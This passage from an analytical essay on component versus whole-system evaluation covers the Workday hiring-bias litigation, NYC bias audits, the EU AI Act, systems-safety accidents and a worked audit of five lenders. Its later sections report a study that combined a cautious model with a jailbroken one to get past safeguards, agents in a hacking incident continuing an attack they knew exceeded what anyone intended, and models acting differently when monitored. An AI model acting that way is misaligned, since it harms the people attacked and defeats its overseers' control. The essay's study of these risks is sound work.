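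Other changes have followed. In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. In December it voted 2–1 to end a 1966 requirement that companies report the race and sex of their workers, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The company reports covered workers, so they couldn't show whether the same applicants kept getting rejected, but the agency had used them for six decades to look for signs of discrimination.

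### One vendor, many employers

The most important current case about shared hiring software is a private lawsuit. In 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, which sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates, so most of what follows is allegation.

A 2024 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024) summarises Mobley's complaint. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him. He says he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, and that another required the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing for Hewlett Packard. He also alleges that Workday's screening tools learn from biased data, that personality tests screen out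 people with depression, and that the screening includes pymetrics, the games-based assessment discussed earlier.

Workday replied that these laws didn't cover it because it was a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin disagreed and allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue. Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination count "any agent of" an employer as an employer, and employers can't escape liability by handing a traditional function such as hiring to someone else. According to the law firm Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, her reasoning relied heavily on how much of the decision Workday's software allegedly made.

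Lin rejected Mobley's theory that Workday is an employment agency and found that he had not adequately alleged that Workday intended to discriminate. At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so she decided only that the remaining claims were plausible.

The agency theory lets a plaintiff sue one company over decisions at many employers, but it doesn't make repeated rejection illegal in itself. Mobley still has to show that the software disadvantages a protected group. An applicant rejected 100 times by unbiased software would have no claim under Title VII.

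His 100 rejections are also weaker evidence than they may seem. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to the Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance, about one person in 2,700 who applied for 100 jobs would get no offers. With so many applicants, some would be rejected 100 times even without bias, and this would happen more often to people who apply for very competitive jobs.

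#### From one applicant to millions

In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a collective action under the federal age discrimination law, allowing applicants aged 40 and over to join Mobley's claim. Workday had argued that people who applied to different employers were in different situations. Lin ruled that they shared the question of how Workday's recommendation system affected older applicants. The standard for preliminary certification is lenient, and she did not decide whether the system had harmed them.

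The group could be very large. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, cites court filings showing that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications using Workday's tools during the relevant period. The number of people is smaller, since one person can submit many applications.

Workday has since lost several attempts to narrow the case. In March 2026 Lin ruled that the age discrimination law covers job applicants as well as employees, as HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. On June 22 she allowed claims under California's discrimination law, including claims by people outside the state who had applied for jobs outside it, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters.

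The June ruling also revived one woman's claim that Workday discriminated against her because of asthma and a history of cancer. She alleges that the software picked up on patterns of medical leave and treatment, HR Dive reported. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. In a denial quoted by Sellers, Workday says that its technology looks only at qualifications and that it tests its products rigorously.

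But the plaintiffs can't check those tests. In May 2026 another judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, ruling that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe the order in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. A company can therefore audit its own software and keep at least some of the evidence out of court.

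On September 14, 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action, and she has scheduled a hearing for March 9, 2027. Workday argues that its customers control how they sort, review and reject applicants, the Black Information Network reports. This again raises the question of whether the plaintiffs can identify a particular practice. They can point to one if thousands of employers use the same recommendations in much the same way, but if each employer sets up the tools differently, Workday can say there are thousands of practices, each needing its own case.

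### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits whether or not anyone has sued. The audits must cover every combination of sex and race or ethnicity, so they report separate results for Black women, whose claims as a group the trial court in *DeGraffenreid* would not hear.

The auditor may omit the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but must explain why and still publish the category's number of applicants and selection rate. A percentage is a poor measure of whether a group is large enough to test. Suppose a tool screens 10,000 people and selects half of the 4,000 white men but only 37.5 percent of a group of 190. The ratio is 0.75 and the gap has a z-score of 3.4, well above the significance threshold, but the auditor may omit the ratio because 190 people are only 1.9 percent of the total. In a pool of 500 people, a group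 of ten makes up exactly 2 percent, so the auditor must calculate its ratio even though ten people are far too few for a reliable result.

The rules also let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose ten employers each have the same numbers of Black and white applicants. Nine of them select half of each group, and the tenth selects half of the white applicants and a quarter of the Black applicants. The tenth employer's own ratio is 0.5, but the combined ratio is 0.95, and it can publish the combined ratio as its audit result. Bommasani and colleagues found this kind of masking in the pymetrics data.

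Combining employers' records could reveal systemic rejection if the auditor matched applicants across employers and counted those whom the tool rejected everywhere. The city doesn't require this, so employers accept the main disadvantage of pooled data without getting this benefit. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone sue under another law.

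Few employers seem to publish audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 legally required notices. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and an employer can decide that its tool does neither, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

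The city has also had trouble telling whether companies comply. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller reported that the city department enforcing the law had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies it examined. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know which software rejected them.

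### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems as products and divides duties between two main parties. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses it. If an employer buys a résumé-screening tool, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The Act classes most systems for hiring and for judging people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

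The provider of a high-risk system has to manage the system's risks, check its training data for likely biases, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and inform the people it affects. Public bodies and lenders that score borrowers must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first using the system, but most private employers don't have to.

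These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending. The European Parliament and the member states' governments both supported a delay the following spring. The duties therefore probably don't bind employers and lenders yet, but that depends on whether the amendment became law before August.

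Even when they apply, none of them requires anyone to measure the combined effect of several systems on one person. An applicant rejected by ten employers can ask each to explain the system's role in its decision, and could receive ten accurate explanations that each cover only one employer's decision. The lenders' assessments have the same limit, because each lender assesses only its own use.

The closest provision concerns monitoring after a system goes on sale. The provider must collect performance data, including data from deployers, and where relevant must analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. A vendor with many clients could use this data to count the people all its clients rejected, if privacy law allowed it to link their records. But "interaction" most naturally means that one system's output affects another, as when a landlord's software uses a credit score. Two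 hiring tools that separately reject the same person don't interact in that sense. A regulator could read the word more broadly, but even then each provider would have the duty separately, and a person rejected by three vendors' tools would appear in three separate sets of records.

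## Should evaluators test the components or the whole system?

Engineers faced this question long before AI agents existed. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, although none of its parts seems to have failed. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, explains that the landing legs gave off stray signals, as expected, when they unfolded during the descent. The software treated those signals as a sign that the spacecraft had landed, as its specification required. It shut down the engines too early, and the spacecraft crashed.

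Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. In a component failure accident, such as a burst pipe, a part doesn't meet its requirements. Here the legs and the software both met theirs, so making either more reliable would not have helped. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the system and that engineers have to control it at that level.

A part can also break its own rules and make the system safer. Leveson notes that operators have often prevented accidents by ignoring prescribed procedures that turned out to be dangerous in the circumstances. An auditor who checked only whether they followed procedure would have faulted them, just as an auditor would have faulted the orchestra that corrected for the soccer try-outs. Dwork and Ilvento warn that testing components alone can't safely establish that the whole system is fair or that it is unfair.

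But the lander also shows that component tests can be useful once somebody has analysed the whole system. That analysis would have supplied the requirement that the software ignore signals from the legs until the spacecraft was near the ground, and an engineer could have tested the software alone against it.

### What a component can't see

A component often lacks the information it would need to avoid a harm. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. A language model that writes it isn't shown the web page behind the link, so it could refuse every phishing request only if it refused to write emails at all. A lender that doesn't know about an applicant's four earlier refusals is in a similar position.

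Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with deliberate misuse and think their argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They also accept that a model should refuse to produce material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't think testing models is useless. François and colleagues, who treat safety as at least as much a property of systems as of models, still call the safety of the underlying model crucial.

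People can also combine models to get around the safeguards of each. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment that split the task of writing insecure code between Claude 3 Opus, which was capable but cautious, and Llama 2 70B, a weaker model with its safeguards bypassed. Each model alone succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, but together they succeeded 43 percent of the time. A test of Claude 3 Opus alone would not have shown how much it could contribute, although this isn't a harm of composition, because one of the two models was plainly unsafe.

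Agents with good goals can also cause trouble. Suppose two agents have the same job of keeping 100 units of a medicine in a warehouse, and the stock falls to 60. Each correctly orders 40 more, and the warehouse ends up with 140. Each agent would pass a test in which it was the only one ordering.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, concludes from such cases that aligned agents may form a misaligned team, and that an aligned team may still do damage once it deals with people, institutions and other teams. Alignment therefore has to be established again at each level. Großmann concedes that none of the experiments cited, including the one on AI organisations, showed that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The experiments show that safety training may not protect a team, which is a weaker claim.

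The argument also poses a problem for testing the whole system. A team of agents belongs to a company, and the company belongs to a market, so every system is a component of a larger one. An evaluator has to stop at some level, and a pass at that level doesn't guarantee a pass at the next.

Improving the components often helps the whole system, but nobody can yet predict how much. Replacing Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap between teams and single agents on two of three tasks, and making each model in a recommender fair separately achieved most of the fairness its engineers wanted. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) states that collusion, spreading errors and leaks between agents "cannot be predicted from single-agent safety evaluations", which is too strong if it means that single-agent tests carry no information.

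### What a test of the whole can miss

A component test can find a fault before anyone gets hurt, and the result goes to someone who can fix it, such as a bank that can correct its model before launch. A gap across a whole market may appear only after thousands of refusals, and measuring it doesn't show who should act. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people like to think of safety as a property of models partly because that would make responsibility clear. The need for someone to make repairs is real, but it isn't evidence that safety is a property of models.

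A whole system can also be arranged in too many ways to test them all. Bajaj and colleagues want developers to test teams of agents in different orders and with different voting rules, and to disclose the arrangement they use. Their four agents could speak in only 24 orders, but ten agents can speak in about 3.6 million. If each of the ten could run on any of five models, each order would have about 9.8 million versions.

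Tests of the whole system can also miss rare failures. Suppose a coding agent makes a dangerous mistake in one program out of 100, a testing agent misses that mistake one time in 100, and a release agent then approves the program one time in 100. A test of the whole team would show this failure about once in a million runs. A tester who gave the bad program directly to the release agent would see it approved about once in 100 tries. The failure may still matter, because a team that runs ten million times would produce it about ten times.

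Finally, a good overall result can hide a faulty component. Leveson describes the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the officer who normally checked them had returned to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule. The captain couldn't see the doors, and no light showed their position.

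Leveson uses the accident to argue for looking at the whole system. The people who designed the ship, planned the harbour and set the timetable didn't know how their decisions would combine. But a few years earlier, one of the *Herald*'s sister ships had sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and arrived safely. Judged by its arrival, that voyage was a success, but a check of the doors would have found the danger. Good totals similarly hid a faulty step in *Connecticut v. Teal* and faulty positions in the pymetrics records.

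Designers can sometimes design a system so that tests of its parts reveal more about the whole. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact unexpectedly and affect one another quickly. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think this is too pessimistic, because engineers can reduce both features. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors, limits how controllers hand over aircraft between them, and keeps planes far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake.

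Adding safety parts can make a system less safe. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as a safety feature in a Michigan nuclear reactor broke off and blocked the coolant, and the core partly melted.

The operator of an AI team can also reduce the number of connections. Ten agents that can all write to each other form 45 pairs, but only nine if each passes its work to the next. However, a chain gives the first agent a great deal of influence, as the loan experiments by Bajaj and colleagues showed. A limit that one agent fails to pass on may also never reach the rest.

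### When component guarantees add up

Differential privacy, as mentioned earlier, does carry over from the parts to the whole. To see why, suppose an agency publishes statistics about a group of people and adds random noise to protect them. A published figure has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for every possible output:

P(output with your record) ≤ e^ε × P(output without your record)

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. If ε is 0.1, your record can make any output at most about 1.105 times as likely, so a reader learns very little about you from it. If the agency publishes k figures, each with fresh noise, the probability of a particular set of figures is the product of their separate probabilities. The largest possible ratio is therefore e^(kε), and the total privacy loss is at most kε. Ten figures with a loss of 0.1 each have a total loss of at most 1, so your record can make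 the whole set at most about 2.7 times as likely.

The agency has to draw new noise for each figure it publishes. Suppose the true count is 40 and the agency publishes 43, then reuses the same noise with the opposite sign and publishes 37. Each figure alone protects people equally well, but their average is exactly the true count. As with lenders whose mistakes coincide, the result depends on how the components' randomness is related.

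Fairness tests usually have no such rule because they measure something weaker. The privacy limit holds for every person, regardless of what the agency has already published. A lender's 10 percent rate of wrongful refusal is an average over all its creditworthy applicants, and the rate could be far higher among those other lenders have refused.

A regulator could in principle close this gap by putting five lenders in a fixed order and requiring each to refuse at most 10 percent of the creditworthy people whom all the earlier ones refused. A creditworthy person's chance of being refused by all five would then be at most 0.1^5, or one in 100,000, however similar the lenders' models were. But a lender can't check that it meets this requirement without the others' records. It may also be unable to meet the requirement, since people whom others have misjudged are often hard to judge.

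#### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers who verify software use a more general method, in which they specify what each component guarantees and what it assumes about the others. If every assumption is covered by another component's guarantee or by a known fact about the environment, engineers can combine the guarantees into a proof about the whole system. Two components may rely on each other, so the proof usually goes step by step. It shows that the system starts in a safe state and that every permitted step keeps it safe.

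*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) applies this idea to layered systems, including supervised teams of AI agents. Each component has a condition that its state must always satisfy, and it votes on every proposed change. A parent component allows a shared step only if all its children agree and the combined change satisfies the parent's own conditions. A computer-checked proof shows that if every component and every parent meets its local guarantees, the whole hierarchy satisfies its specification.

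If one agent deletes backups and another rebuilds the database under the earlier rules, both could check the rules at the same moment and each find that it may go ahead. A failed rebuild could then destroy the only copy. A parent could require that at least one complete copy exist after every step, in which case it would accept either proposal alone but reject the two together.

A parent that rejected every proposal would never lose any data either. Gopinath therefore sets two limits on a system's behaviour:

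required behaviour ⊆ possible behaviour ⊆ permitted behaviour

The system must be able to do everything required of it and nothing that isn't permitted. In the example, it might be required to rebuild the database when an authorised person asks and a backup exists.

To use this method on AI agents, someone has to specify where the system ends, which events count, what the environment may do, and what is required and permitted. A proof about the two agents wouldn't cover an administrator who can delete files without going through the parent. If the operator changes the model or the rules, the proof must cover the change, including actions already under way. Gopinath acknowledges that someone must still prove that real software and its effects on the world match the mathematical model.

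It is also hard to prove properties of language models. Großmann cites results showing that checking whether a network behaves as specified on every possible input is NP-hard for a simple kind of network, and that no general method of checking exists for the most expressive kinds. These results concern the worst case and don't rule out proofs about narrow tasks.

An operator can avoid part of the problem by letting the language model propose actions while a much simpler program decides which ones to allow. The proof needs to cover only the simpler program, but that program can enforce only conditions that someone can write down. It is easy to write "always keep one complete copy", but much harder to write a rule that would have stopped the AI consultancy's plan to target poor borrowers.

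### An audit of five lenders

Lenders have given each other no such guarantees, so a regulator can learn the combined effect of their decisions only by measuring it. Suppose five banks offer small personal loans in one region. The regulator lets each bank wrongly refuse up to 10 percent of creditworthy applicants, and wants at most 1 percent of creditworthy applicants to be left without an offer from any bank.

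The auditor first defines the outcome that matters to borrowers, which Dwork and Ilvento call the "salient outcome". Here it is receiving at least one loan offer. The definition needs a maximum interest rate, because otherwise a bank could satisfy it by offering everyone a loan at a ruinous rate. It also needs a time limit, since an offer that arrives after a month may be too late to pay for a car repair.

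The auditor next sets the boundary of the audit, which includes the five banks and the suppliers they share. If three of the banks use one vendor's model and all five buy records from the same credit bureau, the audit covers that vendor and the bureau. If the auditor left out a sixth lender that accepts many people the banks refuse, the audit would exaggerate the problem.

The auditor can start with the banks' existing records, linking each person's applications and counting the people refused everywhere they applied. Matching errors will hide some of them. If each bank's record has a 2 percent chance of not matching, the linked data will show all five refusals for only about 90 percent (0.98^5) of the people refused by all five banks. Most people also apply to only one or two banks and stop once they have an offer, so the auditor can't tell what the other banks would have decided.

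A better test is therefore to ask 10,000 new applicants for permission to have all five banks consider them. Each bank refuses 2,000 of them, and 900 people are refused by all five. This test still leaves out people who never apply because they expect a refusal.

Someone has to lend to the 900 to find out how many are creditworthy, because people can't show that they would repay a loan they never got. Suppose the regulator pays for loans to 300 of them, chosen at random, and 120 repay. That is 40 percent, so 360 of the 900, give or take 50, were probably creditworthy. If the loans are $1,000 each, the 180 defaults could cost up to $180,000. Defaulting can also hurt the borrowers, so the regulator should keep these defaults off their credit records.

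Everyone else takes a loan from a bank that accepted them, and the auditor follows those loans too:

| | Applicants | Creditworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Refused by any one bank | 2,000 | 800 |
| Refused by all five | 900 | about 360 |
| Accepted by at least one | 9,100 | 7,640 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | about 8,000 |

Each bank wrongly refuses 800 of 8,000 creditworthy people, or 10 percent, so all five banks pass. But 360 of the 8,000, or 4.5 percent, get no offer from any bank, far over the limit of 80. If the banks' mistakes were independent, we would expect fewer than one such person (8,000 × 0.1^5 = 0.08).

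#### Finding the cause

As with the pymetrics applicants, an excess over the independence baseline doesn't show why refusals cluster. To trace the cause, the auditor changes one thing at a time and has the banks score the same people again. The 300 people with test loans are especially useful, since the auditor knows which of them repaid. Suppose the results are:

| Change | Repayers who now get an offer (of 120) | Defaulters who now get an offer (of 180) | Estimated creditworthy people with no offer |
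|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 360 |
| Three banks stop sharing a model | 17 | 20 | 309 |
| Bureau adds rent payments | 80 | 30 | 120 |
| Both | 96 | 44 | 72 |

The last column shows the number of repayers still without an offer, multiplied by three because the test loans went to a third of the 900. These figures are correct only if nobody who had an offer loses it. The auditor must check this by rescoring all 10,000, because corrections can take away offers as well as create them, as happened when two lenders equalised their error rates and began refusing the same people.

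The shared model explains little of the harm in this example. Most of the people whom all five banks wrongly refused had never borrowed before, so the bureau had almost no data on them. Its records were accurate, and it had no duty to collect rent payments. Every component met its standard, and the most useful fix is at the bureau, which an audit of the banks would not have examined.

The regulator could require the bureau to accept rent records, or pay it to do so. Even both changes together might not be enough, because the estimate of 72 is below the limit of 80 but has a margin of error of about 28 either way.

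The regulator can also help people before anyone finds the cause. Dulac and colleagues observe that a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone predicting every way it might sink. The equivalent here is a careful human review for anyone all five banks refuse. Of every 10,000 applicants, 900 would get a review, and about four in ten of those 900 would repay a loan.

Evaluators would still need to audit each bank separately. If one bank refused every applicant from some minority and the other four accepted them, the joint outcome could look excellent despite the first bank's discrimination.

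#### Who would hold the data?

The audit needs a file showing which banks refused which customers, and many people would reasonably not want such a file to exist. The banks could replace each customer's identity number with a code scrambled using a secret key. The key is needed because, if the numbers have nine digits and the scrambling method is public, anyone could otherwise scramble all one billion possible numbers and match the results to the codes. The auditor must not have the key, so an independent body could hold it and give the auditor only the codes and decisions.

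Published results can also reveal information about individuals, and the privacy guarantee can limit this. If the regulator wants a total privacy loss of at most 1, it can publish 20 counts with a loss of 0.05 each. With the standard method, the noise would shift each count by about 20 on average. That is small compared with the 900 people refused everywhere, but larger than a count of 12 Black women over 50, so protecting people's privacy makes it harder to see what happens to small groups.

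The banks shouldn't run the audit themselves. If they could see one another's refusals, they might copy them, which would make the problem worse. A bank also has little reason to pay for an audit that may reveal a problem it can't fix. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that developers may prefer not to discover kinds of misuse they can't prevent, and they recommend that third parties lead such tests. A financial regulator or a national statistics office would probably be the best choice for lending, because it doesn't sell loans and could have the legal power to demand records.

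*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that commercial secrecy will hinder tests involving several AI developers, and suggests that governments help arrange them, for example through their AI safety institutes. Testing is much easier for an operator that runs all the agents in a team, because it can keep every message, rerun a task with one agent or instruction changed, and see whether the result improves.

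### What evaluators test now

In February 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reported no known security tests of leading models that covered more than one system. That has started to change. Researchers, many of them at Anthropic, have since compared single agents with teams built on several Claude models, including Mythos Preview. A 2026 survey of agent benchmarks treats risks that arise between agents as a separate category.

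But these tests cover a small part of the problem. Bajaj and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that evaluation and governance still focused almost exclusively on individual models. They also object that benchmarks usually fix one arrangement of agents and treat it as a technical detail. The experiments on Claude teams varied the arrangement, but they don't show what happens when agents from rival companies interact, or how often teams in actual use cause harm.

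Evaluators discover some effects of combining agents only after an incident. Großmann describes how METR, which tests AI models, investigated a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The agents had recognised that the attack went beyond what anyone intended, but they carried on. One wrote that the task was otherwise impossible and gave "peers doing it" as another reason to continue. If that agent had been tested alone, it would have had no peers to follow.

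Monitoring after release could catch such behaviour sooner, but Großmann cites recent audits that found gaps in current monitoring systems, and research showing that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know about it. Tests before release can mislead in a similar way, since models trained on descriptions of safety evaluations refuse harmful requests more often on benchmarks. These tests also can't include agents that other companies haven't built yet. Großmann wants developers to keep assessing AI's effects on society after release instead of relying on a single certificate.

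Whole-system testing is further behind in hiring and lending, because neither New York City's audit law nor the EU's AI Act requires anyone to count the people whom every employer or lender refuses.
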